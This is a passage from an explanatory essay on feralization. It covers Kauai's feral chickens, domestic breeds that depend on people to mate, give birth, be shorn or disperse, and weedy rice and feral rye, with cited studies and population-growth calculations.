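The breed of the domestic ancestors is also uncertain. Martin Cerezo and colleagues favour White Leghorns, which a Hawaiian hatchery sells. On average, 12% of the feral birds' DNA segments best matched a Leghorn-derived line and 12% matched junglefowl, while an even split among the nine donor groups would have given each 11%. Meat breeds matched less well, as expected, because they struggle to breed even on farms.

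If Leghorns did contribute to Kauai's feral chickens, junglefowl ancestry may have been valuable, because Leghorn hens seldom go broody. An escaped Leghorn hen could lay eggs fathered by a junglefowl cock, but another hen would have had to hatch them. Leghorn cocks could mate with junglefowl hens, which do go broody.

### Storms and food

Christmas bird counts suggest that chicken numbers on Kauai roughly tripled in the two decades after 1992. They grew by an average of about 6% a year, which is slow for a bird that can rear several chicks at a time. The counts record birds seen per hour of searching, so they would also rise if chickens moved closer to roads and houses.

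The hurricanes probably released many birds at once, which would have made the population less likely to die out by chance than a small group. But escapes in 1982 and 1992 can explain continued growth long afterwards only if the birds could also survive and breed well in the wild. The increase also began before the second storm. Pyle and Pyle (2017), in *The Birds of the Hawaiian Islands*, report rising counts around Lihue, the island's main town, between 1972 and 1991, and attribute the rise at least partly to tourists feeding junglefowl at Kokeʻe State Park.

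Food from people is therefore a serious alternative to the storm explanation. Van der Vliet and Jansen note that people still debate whether Kauai's fowl are self-sustaining, and this food may be part of the reason. Escaped pets can hardly account for such a large population, so births among the fowl probably sustain it. It is less clear whether those births would be enough without scraps and handouts.

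### The mongoose explanation

The usual explanation for Kauai's abundance of chickens is that the island has no established mongoose population. Sugar planters brought small Indian mongooses to Hawaii from Jamaica in 1883 to kill rats, according to ACAP's *Keeping Kauai free of mongooses remains a priority*. They now live on Hawaii Island, Maui, Molokai and Oahu, but not on Kauai or Lanai. *Moa* (Young, 2024) quotes an older account that junglefowl had once been wild on all the main islands but were by then numerous only on Kauai.

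Mongooses eat eggs and chicks, and also attack larger birds. *Mongoose Captured on Kauai* (Hawai‘i Department of Agriculture and Biosecurity, 2023) reports that a worker at Kauai's Nawiliwili Harbor saw one chasing a chicken in May 2023. In the example above, if every hen brooded, mongooses would have to kill half of the chicks that would otherwise live to breed to stop the population from growing. Such losses seem possible for a ground-nesting bird, but nobody appears to have measured them in Hawaii's chickens.

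The comparison between islands is flawed because people chose where to release the birds. A resident recalled in The Garden Island, a Kauai newspaper, that people released ground-nesting birds on Kauai during wartime, including large numbers of junglefowl, because the island had no mongooses. Kauai may therefore have more fowl partly because more were released there.

Mongooses do not completely prevent chickens from living in the wild. Researchers have described wild populations on Oahu, where mongooses are well established. Kauai also has predators, including feral cats and pigs.

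Guineafowl, African ground birds also kept as poultry, evidently needed more than the absence of mongooses to establish a lasting population in Hawaii. According to Pyle and Pyle, game officials released 23,191 of them there between 1929 and 1939, about two-thirds on Kauai and Lanai, the two islands without mongooses. Kauai alone received 8,408, nearly ten times the number of junglefowl released in 1939. The guineafowl may have established themselves briefly, but they were declining through the 1940s and did not persist.

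Mongooses are the best explanation so far for why chickens are scarcer on the other islands. Climate and food from people differ too little across Hawaii to account for it, and junglefowl once lived on all the main islands. Mongooses probably reduce chicken numbers more than they prevent chickens from establishing. *Mongoose Captured on Kaua‘i* (2025), from the Hawai‘i Department of Agriculture and Biosecurity, reports that trappers caught a young female mongoose at the same Kauai harbour in September 2025. If mongooses accidentally became established there, researchers could test their effect more rigorously by comparing bird counts from before and after.

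### Bermuda and warm towns

Bermuda shows that chickens can thrive without recent junglefowl ancestry. Nobody is known to have released junglefowl there, but by 2011 the islands had more than 30,000 feral chickens on 53 km² of land, or over 560 per km². Some have extra toes or the unusual combs of show breeds.

Bermuda's residents have long imported fancy breeds, including Orpingtons, Brahmas and Old English Game. Hens of these breeds go broody much more readily than Leghorns, so the founders of Bermuda's feral population probably had this behaviour from the start. The feral birds' small size could be a return to the junglefowl's build, or they could have inherited it from bantams, which were among the imported breeds.

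Bermuda shares several advantages with Kauai: a subtropical climate, no native land carnivores and a damaging storm. Local authorities think Hurricane Emily in 1987 set off the rapid growth of the island's feral chicken population. *Scientists Study Bermuda's Feral Chickens* (Bernews, 2026) quotes a study that describes the population as self-sustaining since at least the mid-1980s, so the storm may have enlarged an existing population. The study found snails, insects, seeds, shoots and household rubbish in the birds' guts. On the scale used for pigeons and dogs, Bermuda's chickens are either subsidised or food-dependent, but gut contents cannot show which.

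Feral chickens also live in towns on or near the mainland, including Miami, New Orleans, Houston and Key West. *Wild Chickens Rule the Streets in Some Beach Towns* (Meiners, 2020) describes them eating leftovers under restaurant tables in Key West. Most of these towns have cats, dogs and raccoons, so chickens do not need an island without predators. They may need the town, which supplies food and keeps some predators away. All four towns have mild winters. Snow would cover much of the food that chickens scratch for, and chicks chill easily, so climate may explain why similar flocks are rare in colder towns.

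There is less evidence from other islands. Norfolk Island, in the South Pacific, has feral chickens that may descend from birds British settlers brought in 1788. *Australian and Pacific contributions to the genetic diversity of Norfolk Island feral chickens* (Langford, Kraitsek and colleagues, 2013) reports six mitochondrial types there from a group that occurs worldwide, so they do little to identify where the birds came from. Fowl live on all the major islands of American Samoa, but the National Park Service says it is unknown whether any population there is fully wild and self-sustaining.

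### Do domestic fowl still fear predators?

Domestic chickens are less anxious than junglefowl in laboratory tests, according to a 2024 study by Gering and colleagues that draws on the team's earlier experiments. A common test places a bird alone in an unfamiliar arena and records how much it moves. Such tests show that domestication has changed chickens' fear responses, but a bird that freezes in an empty arena may be no better at escaping a cat.

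For feral birds, the evidence is even less direct. Selection seems to have favoured certain regions of the genome in Bermuda's chickens. Of the nine identifiable genes in those regions, five are linked to anxiety or related behaviour, mostly in human studies. Gering and colleagues suggest that wariness may have returned, but say that competition between birds or the demands of finding food could also explain the result.

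A better experiment would hatch eggs from feral, junglefowl and laying flocks in incubators, rear the chicks together and expose them all to the same model hawk and cat. Differences between the flocks in alarm calls, hiding and flight would then probably be genetic. A second group reared by experienced hens could show how much chicks learn. Upbringing could matter a lot, as it seemed to for the domestic rabbits that Stodart and Myers released from cages and enclosures.

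### Ducks, geese, guineafowl and turkeys

Gering and colleagues' review of feralization lists turkeys, mallards and Muscovy ducks among domesticated animals that have gone feral, but being listed does not mean the populations lasted. Records from Hawaii are more detailed.

| Birds in Hawaii | Stock | Outcome | Strength as a test of domestic birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guineafowl | Reared on a game farm | Failed after more than 23,000 releases; a few small flocks seen since | Moderate; the stock's degree of domestication is unclear |
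| Domestic geese | Escaped farm and pond birds | No viable wild population; sightings of up to seven birds | Weak; few escaped |
| Muscovy ducks | Domestic | Some breeding and a high count of 310 in 2001, but people feed most of them | Weak; nobody has removed the food |

Muscovy ducks, which people in tropical America domesticated before Columbus arrived, have kept more of the traits they need to live without people than laying hens have. They hatch their own eggs and can perch in trees. One flock on Hawaii Island reached 60 birds in 2016.

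Most other domestic ducks descend from the mallard, which is common in the wild across much of the northern hemisphere. Escaped farm ducks can therefore breed with wild mallards, and after several generations their descendants may look like wild birds. Hunters in eastern North America have also released large numbers of game-farm mallards. A local increase in mallards might come from farmyard ducks, game-farm birds or wild migrants, and only genetic tests can tell them apart. Geese present a similar problem in Europe, where domestic geese can join flocks of wild greylags.

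Turkeys are the most misleading case because the wild turkeys now widespread in the United States were never domesticated. They are widespread mainly because wildlife agencies trapped wild birds and moved them to new places, so their success does not show whether farm turkeys could go feral. Earlier releases of pen-reared turkeys, which mostly failed, are more relevant, but many of those birds had wild ancestry, and their upbringing may have harmed them as much as their genes did.

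### Recorded failures and missing records

The guineafowl releases are a documented failure because officials recorded how many birds they released and observers later looked for them. Observers also recorded the escapes of geese in Hawaii and found no lasting population, but this is a weaker case because so few birds escaped that most groups might have died out by chance alone.

Ordinary farm chickens in temperate countries are largely presumed to fail to establish feral populations. Farmers rarely report a few missing hens, and a fox may kill them before anyone else notices. A small flock could also breed in a wood for three years and die out unrecorded, or survive beside a farm and be mistaken for the farmer's own. The share of escapes that fail is therefore unknown, though probably very high. Measuring it would require releasing known numbers of marked hens and cocks of several breeds,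 then counting the chicks that live to breed without food from people.

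## Animals bred to need human help

Besides weakening broodiness in hens, breeders have made it harder for turkeys to mate, for some cattle and dogs to give birth, and for silkmoths to fly. Animals inherit these weaknesses, whereas a street dog that feeds on refuse may need people only because of where it lives.

How much such a loss matters depends on how many animals can still manage alone. Let *x* be the share of females that complete the affected step, such as mating or giving birth, without help. The growth equation becomes

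λ = *s* + *x* × *f* × *j*

If *x* is zero, λ equals adult survival, which is below 1, so the group dies out in any habitat. If *x* is low but above zero, the group may still grow where food is plentiful and predators are few, and natural selection can favour the females that reproduce without help.

| Function | Animal | Help from people | Barrier or cost | Whole species? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mating | Broad-breasted turkey | Artificial insemination | Close to a barrier | No |
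| Birth | Belgian Blue cattle | Caesarean section | Large cost | No |
| Mating and birth | Bulldog | Both of these | Large cost | No |
| Shedding | Merino and similar sheep | Shearing | Moderate cost | No |
| Growth | Meat chicken | Rationed feed for breeding birds | Large cost | No |
| Movement and feeding | Silkworm | Indoor rearing on picked leaves | Apparently a barrier | Yes |

### Three routes to dependence

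Sometimes breeders want the harmful trait itself. Wild sheep moult every year, but a Merino's fleece keeps growing until someone shears it. Farmers sell the fleece, so they bred from the sheep that grew the most wool.

In other cases the harm is a side effect. One gene often influences several parts of the body (pleiotropy), so selection for one effect brings the others with it. Gering and colleagues note that separate genes lying close together can produce the same pattern, because they are usually inherited together. For many traits, researchers cannot yet tell which explanation is right. The difference matters for an escaped population because the reshuffling of genes over generations can separate neighbouring genes, allowing natural selection to remove the harmful one, but cannot separate two effects of a single gene.

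Relaxed selection is the third route. When people supply food, warmth and protection, animals with a damaged gene for flight or stamina breed as well as the rest, and such mutations build up. Domestic geese have accumulated an unusually large number of protein-changing mutations in genes for oxygen transport, perhaps because they no longer need to fly. Domestic yaks also have more protein-changing mutations in their mitochondrial genes than wild yaks, which live in the cold, thin air of the Tibetan plateau.

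Human care can make harmful mutations more common, and a textbook formula estimates by how much. Suppose a mutation harms only animals with two copies, reducing their survival and breeding by a fraction *c*. If it arises at a rate *μ* per generation, its frequency settles at about √(*μ* ÷ *c*). With *μ* at 1 in 100,000 and *c* at 10%, the frequency is 1%, and one animal in 10,000 has two copies. If human care cuts *c* to 0.1%, the frequency rises to 10%, and one animal in 100 has two copies.

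New mutations alone would need more than 9,000 generations to produce that rise, and sheep and cattle have had only a few thousand since domestication. Small breeding groups speed up the rise, because chance can make a rare mutation common within a few generations. Gering and colleagues list dogs and horses among the species with an excess of harmful mutations. A complex ability such as flight depends on many genes, so mutations in many different places can damage it.

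### Turkeys that rarely mate successfully

Artificial insemination has been standard for commercial turkeys since the 1960s, according to *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm* (Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026). Selection for weight and breast meat has left the males (toms) much larger than the hens and poor at transferring semen. At 16 weeks, turkeys from a selected line weighed 16.4 kg, compared with 6.7 kg for those from an unselected line. Farm staff usually collect semen from each tom once a week. They inseminate each hen three times in the first week and weekly after that.

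Nielsen and colleagues see no viable alternative to artificial insemination for heavy and medium-weight turkey lines. That does not prove that every tom is incapable of mating, because farms also use artificial insemination to protect hens from the toms' claws and to keep fewer toms. Nielsen and colleagues also say that natural mating in heavy birds gives lower fertilisation, so some eggs are still fertilised.

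Even so, a low rate of mating success alone would prevent establishment. If half of all hens survive each year and each hen that mates successfully adds 0.6 daughters that live to breed, the population's yearly growth factor is λ = 0.5 + 0.6*x*, where *x* is the share of hens that mate successfully. At least about 83% of hens must then mate successfully to keep numbers steady.

Less food could change the result. Heavy toms can have trouble standing and moving, and some farms limit breeding toms to as little as 80% of what they would eat. A tom that had to find its own seeds and insects might starve, but if it survived, it would grow more slowly and might mate better. Nobody appears to have tested this.

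An escaped flock could also look more successful than it was. Sperm can survive in a hen's storage glands for three weeks or more, so a recently inseminated hen could lay fertile eggs after escaping. Commercial hens still seek nests, and some go broody. An escaped hen might therefore hatch young in the woods, but those young would face the same mating problem a year later.

This problem is limited to commercial lines. Traditional "heritage" turkeys mate naturally, and many local breeds are far lighter. *Morphological Characterization of Two Light Italian Turkey Breeds* reports that toms average 6.4 kg in Tunisia and 3.4 kg in Nigeria.

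### Belgian Blue cattle and caesareans

Belgian Blues are "double-muscled", meaning they have far more muscle than ordinary cattle. They lack working myostatin, a protein that limits muscle growth. *Double Muscling in Cattle* (Fiems, 2012) traces this to 11 missing letters of DNA in one gene. A 600 kg double-muscled bull yields about 319 kg of meat, compared with 250 kg from a Belgian Blue bull of the same weight without the trait.

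The same mutation makes birth difficult. Calves can weigh 50 kg, and a first calf averages 9.0% of its mother's weight, compared with 7.5% in Holsteins. Double-muscled cows also have narrower pelvises. In Charolais cattle, their pelvic opening is 10% smaller than that of other cows. Vets in Belgium deliver most purebred Belgian Blue calves by caesarean, with estimates usually above 90%.

Caesarean rates overstate how many cows need the operation, because vets often perform planned caesareans without waiting to see whether the cow could give birth naturally. The breed's history is better evidence that its calving difficulty is real. People had known of double muscling for decades, but breeders exploited it fully only after the Second World War, when anaesthesia, antibiotics and new surgical methods made routine caesareans possible.

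A feral herd could not tolerate even a modest rate of failed births. In the example cattle herd used earlier, 90% of cows survive each year and each adds 0.18 daughters that live to breed. Suppose every cow gives birth once a year and a failed birth kills both mother and calf. If a share *u* of births succeeds, both terms shrink in proportion:

λ = 0.90*u* + 0.18*u* = 1.08*u*

A herd shrinks if *u*, the share of cows that can calve without help, is below about 93%. At 90%, it would shrink by about 3% a year and eventually die out.

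Double muscling causes other problems that would matter on open range. Compared with ordinary cattle, double-muscled bulls have hearts about 15% lighter, digestive tracts 17% lighter and lungs 19% lighter. They overheat sooner and tire faster, and severe exercise can kill them. They also eat less, so they need richer feed. In one comparison, double-muscled Charolais bulls needed less feed per kilogram of growth than ordinary bulls when they could eat freely, but more when keepers cut the ration to 75%. *Welfare of beef cattle* also links double muscling to breathing, leg, heat and calving problems. An escaped Belgian Blue would therefore probably do badly on poor winter grazing even if she calved without trouble.

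### How many bulldogs can give birth unaided?

Gering and colleagues describe bulldogs as virtually incapable of mating effectively because of their short, stout build. Birth is also difficult because the puppies have large heads and their mothers have flattened pelvises. UFAW's *Dystocia due to Foetal-Pelvic Disproportion* calls unassisted birth impossible.

Estimates of how often bulldogs need human help to breed differ widely. For *International breeder inquiry into the reproduction of the English bulldog*, Wydooghe, Berghmans and colleagues surveyed breeders about 39 females. Breeders had used artificial insemination for 74.4% of them, and 94.8% of deliveries were caesareans. DogWellNet's *Dystocia in breeding bitches* cites a 2010 study that placed the bulldog among the ten UK pedigree breeds with the highest caesarean rates. But in an owner survey, *Great expectations, inconvenient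 truths, and the paradoxes of the dog-owner relationship*, 48.3% of the 87 bulldogs that had bred had delivered all their litters without veterinary help.

Both surveys relied on what people reported, and neither sampled bulldogs at random. As with Belgian Blues, planned caesareans also make it hard to tell how many mothers could have given birth unaided. Still, unless about 40 owners were mistaken, the owner survey shows that some bulldogs can. The share that can do so is uncertain, and probably well below that of most breeds.

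Bulldogs have poor prospects even with the more favourable birth figure. If 26% mate without help and 48% of those give birth without help, only about 12% complete both steps. If those females had three daughters a year, like the Abruzzo dogs, and 22% of pups survived to one year, as in Alabama, *x* × *f* × *j* would be about 0.08. At least 92% of adults would then have to survive each year, before counting mothers that die in labour. Breeders also use insemination when a chosen male lives far away, so more than 26% could perhaps mate naturally. If all of them could, the required adult survival would fall to 68%. Some free-living dogs might achieve that, but probably not dogs that struggle to breathe in hot weather.

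### Sheep that have to be shorn

An ordinary Merino grows roughly 5 kg of wool a year. A Merino called Shrek avoided shearers in New Zealand for about six years and was carrying about 27 kg of wool when musterers caught him in 2004. Rescuers near Canberra found another, Chris, in 2015 with more than 40 kg. In 2021 a sheep called Baarack turned up in Victoria with about 35 kg, underweight and barely able to see past his fleece.

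These animals show that a wool sheep can live for years without shearing. They are poor evidence of how many do, because nobody reports the strays that die in the bush. A lone male also can't show whether ewes in the same condition could rear lambs. The feral flocks on Campbell Island and Santa Cruz are better evidence that enough ewes can do so to sustain a flock, at least in some places.

An overgrown fleece can cover a sheep's eyes, trap heat and hold a great deal of rainwater. Blowflies lay eggs in soiled wool, and their maggots eat into the skin. A sheep that rolls onto its back may be unable to get up. These problems can lower survival without preventing breeding outright, but sheep populations can withstand few extra losses. In the first sheep example, the population would stop growing if an overgrown fleece cut adult survival by just five percentage points.

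How much a heavy fleece harms feral sheep depends on the climate. Campbell Island is cold and windy, which limits both heat stress and blowflies. Much of Australia's sheep country is hot for part of the year and has many blowflies. Fleece may therefore be one more reason why sheep did not go feral on the Australian mainland as goats did. Santa Cruz is a partial counterexample, since sheep went feral there despite its warm, dry summers.

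### Meat chickens that outgrow their hearts and legs

Meat chickens can gain weight faster than their legs and circulation can support. Gering and colleagues report that disorders of the skeleton, metabolism, circulation and reproduction kill up to 20% of a flock, and they attribute these disorders to selection for rapid growth. Many flocks lose far fewer birds, but these losses occur within about six weeks, and a feral chicken must live for roughly six months before it can breed.

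If 20% of the birds died every six weeks, only 38% would be alive at 26 weeks, even without predators or hunger. In the earlier chicken example, half of all hens survive each year, and a flock in which every hen broods has a λ of 1.5. If only 38% as many chicks reached breeding age, λ would fall to 0.88. With losses of 5% every six weeks, 80% would reach that age and λ would be 1.3, provided every hen brooded.

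Real death rates would change, perhaps rising as the birds grew heavier or falling because birds that found their own food would grow more slowly. Breeding companies slow growth by rationing feed to the parents of meat chickens, so that these birds stay healthy enough to mate, which they usually do naturally. Scarce food in the wild might restrain growth in the same way, but a bird with a large appetite and heavy body could starve or be killed by a cat first. Growth disorders therefore make it much harder for these birds to live wild, but not impossible, and the disorders vary with diet far more than a Belgian Blue's pelvis does.

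### Silkworms outdoors

The domestic silkworm is the caterpillar of *Bombyx mori*, a moth that people in China bred from the wild *Bombyx mandarina* at least 5,000 years ago. *カイコの宿主情報*, a profile of the species from Japan's agriculture ministry (MAFF), describes how farmers rear it indoors on mulberry leaves or feed made from them. The adult has wings but cannot fly, and it lives for seven to ten days without eating.

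The domestic silk moth's flightlessness probably has more to do with its soft wings and disorganised flight muscles than with its weight. *Flight Muscle and Wing Mechanical Properties are Involved in Flightlessness* (Lu, Liang and colleagues, 2020) compared three domestic strains with wild moths and found both defects in the domestic moths. Domestic males were lighter than wild females, yet the wild females could fly. Relaxed selection could have produced these defects. Lu and colleagues also think people selected for flightlessness, because moths that stay put are easier to breed, so both processes may have acted together.

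Flightlessness alone would not keep domestic silk moths from living in the wild. Females of some wild moths cannot fly either, and a domestic male can walk to a female by following her scent. The greater problem is that few caterpillars would reach a mulberry tree from eggs laid at a distance. In one trial that MAFF describes, about 70% of newly hatched caterpillars died before they could crawl 50 cm.

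Shimoda and Kanekatsu (2016) released silkworm caterpillars of three ages on mulberry trees, their food plant, and all died before forming pupae (*Walking activity of silkworm larvae and the possibility of survival*). In outdoor tests by Kômoto, Tsuda and colleagues, birds, wasps, ants and carrion beetles quickly ate both caterpillars and moths (*Development of methods for risk assessment of transgenic silkworms rearing on biodiversity*). The white adult moths are also easier to see on mulberry bark than the brown wild ones.

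These trials are less conclusive than they sound, because silkworms lay so many eggs. A female lays about 500, half of them female. With one generation a year and no adults surviving to the next, λ is 250 × *j*, so numbers hold steady if 0.4% of the young live to breed. Even at that survival rate, a trial that began with 300 hatchlings would have no survivors about 30% of the time. The deaths of older caterpillars are stronger evidence, since these had already survived their smallest and most fragile stages.

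Japan's silk industry provides a much larger test. In 1930, 40% of the country's farming households raised silkworms and harvested 400,000 tonnes of cocoons, or about 200 billion cocoons at roughly 2 g each. Farmers must have lost or thrown away enormous numbers of caterpillars, yet MAFF knows of no report of a feral population in Japan.

### Has the silkworm ever gone feral?

A review by Gering and colleagues lists the domestic silkworm, *Bombyx mori*, in a table of domesticated species that have gone feral. The review does not describe a feral silkworm population or give a place or date for one. The entry's only reference, Lecocq (2018) in *Insects*, is cited for the age of domestication. *A Review of the Implications of Heterozygosity and Inbreeding on Germplasm Biodiversity*, however, states that domestication has left the species unable to survive in the wild.

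The table entry for feral silkworms is probably a mistake. It may come from confusion with the ailanthus silkmoth, a different species that breeders had changed far less. People brought that moth to Europe and North America for silk, and it established itself in several cities. The best evidence against feral silkworms comes from Japan, so a population could in principle exist somewhere warmer or with fewer predators. Until someone identifies one, the silkworm is best classed with the domesticated species that have never gone feral.

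No known strain of silkworm lives independently of people. The three strains that Lu and colleagues found to be flightless were a traditional variety, a commercial one and an inbred laboratory one. Belgian Blues and bulldogs also need human help, but they belong to species with many self-sustaining populations.

### Would crossing with hardier stock help?

Crossing should work fastest when one gene causes most of the problem. A Belgian Blue bred to an ordinary animal produces calves that each have one working copy of the myostatin gene, and full double muscling requires two faulty copies. One working copy may not restore a normal pelvis, however, since Fiems cites work on Piedmontese cattle in which the pelvic opening narrowed with each copy of the mutation. If the crossbred animals mated among themselves, a quarter of their calves would have two faulty copies. If none of those calves bred,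 the share would fall to 11% in the next generation, 6% in the one after, and under 1% after ten generations.

The success of a cross also depends on whether the mother or the father is the heavily bred parent. An ordinary cow can usually deliver a Belgian Blue bull's calf, and dairy farmers often make this cross, but a double-muscled cow mated to an ordinary bull would still have to push the calf through her narrow pelvis. In turkeys, the cross is more promising when the hen is the commercial bird. A heavy tom may fail to mate with any hen, but a light tom could fertilise a commercial hen, who can then lay and perhaps brood the eggs.

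Many genes affect a turkey's weight, so the change would be more gradual. If the young from the first cross were midway in weight between the selected and unselected lines, they would weigh about 11.6 kg at 16 weeks on farm feed. Crossing them with the unselected line would bring the next generation down to about 9.1 kg. Sheep farmers who want to stop shearing already do something similar, crossing wool ewes with rams of shedding breeds for several generations.

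Evidence for dogs is less direct. The Royal Veterinary College (2019) found that French bulldogs, a flat-faced breed separate from bulldogs, were 15.9 times as likely as crossbred dogs to have difficult births. The crossbreds had varied ancestry, so the comparison does not show how much a single cross would help a bulldog's daughters give birth. A bulldog mother would still have to deliver the first crossbred litter.

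Silkworms can produce fertile young with wild *Bombyx mandarina*, and Shimoda and Kanekatsu found that newly hatched hybrids were more active than domestic caterpillars but less active than wild ones. Such crosses seem to be very rare outdoors. According to MAFF, researchers tested 4,192 wild moths from Japanese districts with present or past silk farming and found no domestic mitochondrial DNA. The test could detect the most likely cross, between a flying wild male and a domestic female, because mothers pass on their mitochondrial DNA. If the sample was representative, fewer than about 0.1% of wild moths have a domestic female in their maternal line. Kômoto and colleagues point out that silk producers kill the pupae inside their cocoons, so domestic moths rarely get the chance to mate with wild ones.

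Turkeys, cattle, dogs and sheep that depend on human help could produce descendants that don't need it by crossing with hardier domestic breeds, and those descendants would still have only domestic ancestry. Silkworms have no hardier domestic breed, so they would have to cross with wild moths. The first hybrids would be half domestic, and crossing them with wild moths again would reduce that to a quarter. Any descendants that survived after that would be wild moths with some domestic ancestry rather than a feral population.

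## Crops that became weeds: rice and rye, with maize as the contrast

Most grain crops need people to sow their seed, but rice and rye have given rise to feral weeds that sow themselves. Maize is not known to have done so without crossing with a wild relative.

A wild grass drops its seeds as they ripen over several weeks, a process called shattering, and many of the seeds lie dormant in the soil until a later season. Early farmers harvested the seeds still on the plant and sowed some of them the next year, which favoured plants that kept their seeds. Sowing also favoured seeds that sprouted at once, and harvesting a whole field together favoured plants that ripened evenly. *QTL for seed shattering and threshability in intermediate wheatgrass* describes the loss of shattering as the change that made plants depend on people to disperse their seeds and therefore to reproduce.

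### Why shedding and dormancy matter so much

An annual plant dies after setting seed, so adult survival drops out of the growth equation. If a plant makes *F* seeds, a share *d* of them reaches the soil, and a share *e* of those grows up and sets seed, then

λ = *F* × *d* × *e*

Lyon, Barroso and Campbell report in *Integrated Management of Feral Rye in Winter Wheat* that feral rye plants from seven Oregon wheat fields made an average of 360 seeds each. If, for illustration, 80% of those seeds fell before harvest, about 288 would reach the soil, and the population would hold steady if one of them replaced the parent plant. If the plant kept 98% of its seeds until harvest, only about seven would fall, and one of those seven would have to replace it.

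Dormancy protects a weed against years in which farmers kill every plant before it sets seed. Lyon and his co-authors cite an experiment in which fewer than 20% of feral rye seeds survived a year in the soil, and fewer than 5% survived two. So up to 18 of the 360 seeds could outlast two such years, whereas none would be left if they had all sprouted in the first autumn. Farmers report that some seeds last five to ten years or more.

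### How weedy rice sheds its grain

Weedy rice belongs to the same species as cultivated rice and grows among it. *Deciphering rice feralization* (Cong, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports crop losses of up to 90% in heavily infested fields.

A thin layer of cells, the abscission layer, joins each rice grain to its stalk and releases the grain when it ripens. Nearly all cultivated rice carries an allele of the gene sh4 that differs from the wild allele by a single DNA letter. *The Role of Standing Variation in the Evolution of Weedines Traits* explains that this change leaves the layer incomplete, so the grain stays on the plant.

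Other genes reduced shedding during domestication. *Genetic dissection of a reduced seed-shattering trait acquired in rice domestication* describes a second gene that partly blocks the abscission layer and a third that closes up the seed head. *Sequence polymorphisms in wild, weedy, and cultivated rice suggest seed-shattering locus sh4* proposes that the crop allele of sh4 spread only after a still unidentified gene had made rice hold its grain. When researchers put the wild allele back into cultivated rice, shedding increased only somewhat. A weed might therefore regain shedding without any change to sh4.

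This happened in the United States, where the weeds still carry the crop allele of sh4 but shed their seeds freely. *Timing is everything* links this shedding to an abscission layer that breaks down early. Cong and colleagues review several experiments in which geneticists looked for the cause by crossing weeds with cultivated rice and checking which stretches of DNA were associated with shedding in the descendants. Crosses with the two main US strains pointed to several regions of the genome and suggested that the strains regained shedding in different ways. A cross between one strain and cultivated rice from its own ancestral group revealed regions that natural selection seems to have favoured since the weed left cultivation. Nobody has yet confirmed which genes in these regions are responsible, for example by disabling them one at a time.

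Weeds that live near wild rice can regain shedding more directly, by crossing with it.

| Weedy rice | Allele at sh4 |
|---|---|
| United States, both main strains | Crop |
| Central China | Crop |
| Colombia | Crop |
| South Asia, descended from cultivated rice | Crop, with two exceptions |
| South Asia, closest to wild rice | Wild |
| Thailand and Malaysia | Wild in some plants, crop in others |

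The Colombian result comes from *Something old, something new*. In *Porous borders at the wild-crop interface promote weed adaptation in Southeast Asia*, Li, Pusadee and colleagues (2024) sequenced 31 weeds from Thailand and Malaysia and compared them with other weedy, cultivated and wild rice, 217 genomes in all. Twelve of the 18 Thai weeds grouped with wild rice. These weeds had long blocks of wild DNA on chromosome 4, which included sh4 and genes for hull colour and the bristles that help seeds disperse.

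Some of the crossing was recent. Rice mostly fertilises itself, so a plant normally has two identical copies of most genes, but several of the South-East Asian weeds had many mismatched copies. Li and colleagues also counted variants found only in wild rice or only in the crop. The Thai weeds closest to wild rice had about three wild variants for every two crop variants. This ratio alone is weak evidence of crossing with wild rice, because one US strain has a similar ratio even though no compatible wild rice grows in the United States.

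Every Thai and Malaysian weed still had the crop allele of a gene for upright growth, so the weeds had not fully reverted to wild rice. A weed that sprawled like wild rice would be easier to spot in a paddy and less able to compete with the crop for light. Natural selection in the field thus seems to have kept some domestication traits and removed others.

### Dormancy from other cultivated rice

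Weedy rice has regained dormancy partly through alleles that survived in older cultivated varieties. The gene Rc controls both dormancy and the red colour of the seed coat, and most weedy rice has red grain. In *Diverse genetic mechanisms underlie worldwide convergent rice feralization*, Qiu, Jia and colleagues (2020) found that the region around Rc differs sharply between weeds and crops in both main branches of Asian rice, indica and japonica.

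Such an allele can come from another domesticated variety. Weeds in eastern China descend mainly from Nanjing11, a high-yielding variety that farmers stopped growing after the 1990s, but Cong and colleagues report that they have acquired blocks of DNA from traditional local varieties, including Rc and several genes that control flowering time. In Japan too, according to *Genomic divergence during feralization reveals both conserved and distinct mechanisms*, crossing with cultivated rice gave some weeds deep dormancy. Weeds that descend from a cross are called exoferal, but all the known ancestors of these weeds were domesticated.

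Shedding is harder to explain in this way. Cong and colleagues describe a search of about 3,000 cultivated varieties for the genetic basis of five weedy traits. Variation within the crop could largely account for the weeds' seed colour but not for the other four traits, which included shedding. New mutations, or combinations of crop alleles that have little effect separately, may therefore have contributed to those four.

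Qiu and colleagues also tested whether weeds had generally reversed domestication. They compared the parts of the genome where weeds differ most from the crop with the parts that early farmers' selection had changed. Excluding South and South-East Asia, where weeds cross with wild rice, only 2.1% overlapped in japonica weeds and 7.6% in indica weeds. Some of the differences may be due to chance in small founding groups, but the low overlap fits the evidence from sh4. Most weeds regained wild-looking traits through changes elsewhere in the genome.

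### How many times rice went feral

Qiu and colleagues analysed 524 weedy plants from 16 countries and concluded that rice had gone feral repeatedly, but did not say how many times. By ancestry, most of the weeds belonged to one of three cultivated groups: indica, japonica or aus (a type from the Indian subcontinent). None was closest to wild rice, though some South-East Asian weeds had wild ancestry. The split into three cultivated groups alone suggests at least three origins.

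They then compared each weed with 4,591 cultivated varieties to find its closest relative. Apart from US weeds, which probably arrived from Asia, most weeds matched varieties from the same country or a neighbouring one. Six varieties were each the closest match for several Asian weeds.

| Variety | Weeds it matched best | Where the weeds grew |
|---|---|---|
| Huk Zo | 38 | Liaoning, north-eastern China |
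| Nanjing11 | 27 | Southern and eastern China |
| Ssal Byeo | 16 | Japan |
| MR 84 | 12 | Malaysia |

The closest variety in a collection may be only a relative of the true ancestor, so Qiu and colleagues checked Nanjing11 by sequencing varieties from its pedigree. The 27 weeds were closer to Nanjing11 than to any of these. If the other five matches are also right, rice went feral at least six times in Asia alone. All 27 weeds could descend from one escape, so the number of weeds does not show the number of origins.

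Crossing also makes the number of escapes from cultivation uncertain, because it can produce a new kind of weed without another escape. Of 95 weedy rice samples from Latin America, 51 were mixtures of indica and aus, probably because two kinds of weed crossed after each had gone feral.

Qiu and colleagues infer from changes in past population size that weedy japonica rice split from the crop less than 1,000 years ago, and that some indica and aus weeds split about 1,000 years earlier. They assumed one generation a year, but seeds that lie dormant for several years make the average generation longer, so the true dates could be older.

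### Feral rye in western North America

Feral rye is a weed of dry farmland in the western United States, mainly in winter wheat. Farmers there grew rye for grain, forage and ground cover, and to protect soil and feed wildlife. Lyon and colleagues report that weed scientists in the Pacific Northwest trace the region's infestations to plants that escaped from these plantings.

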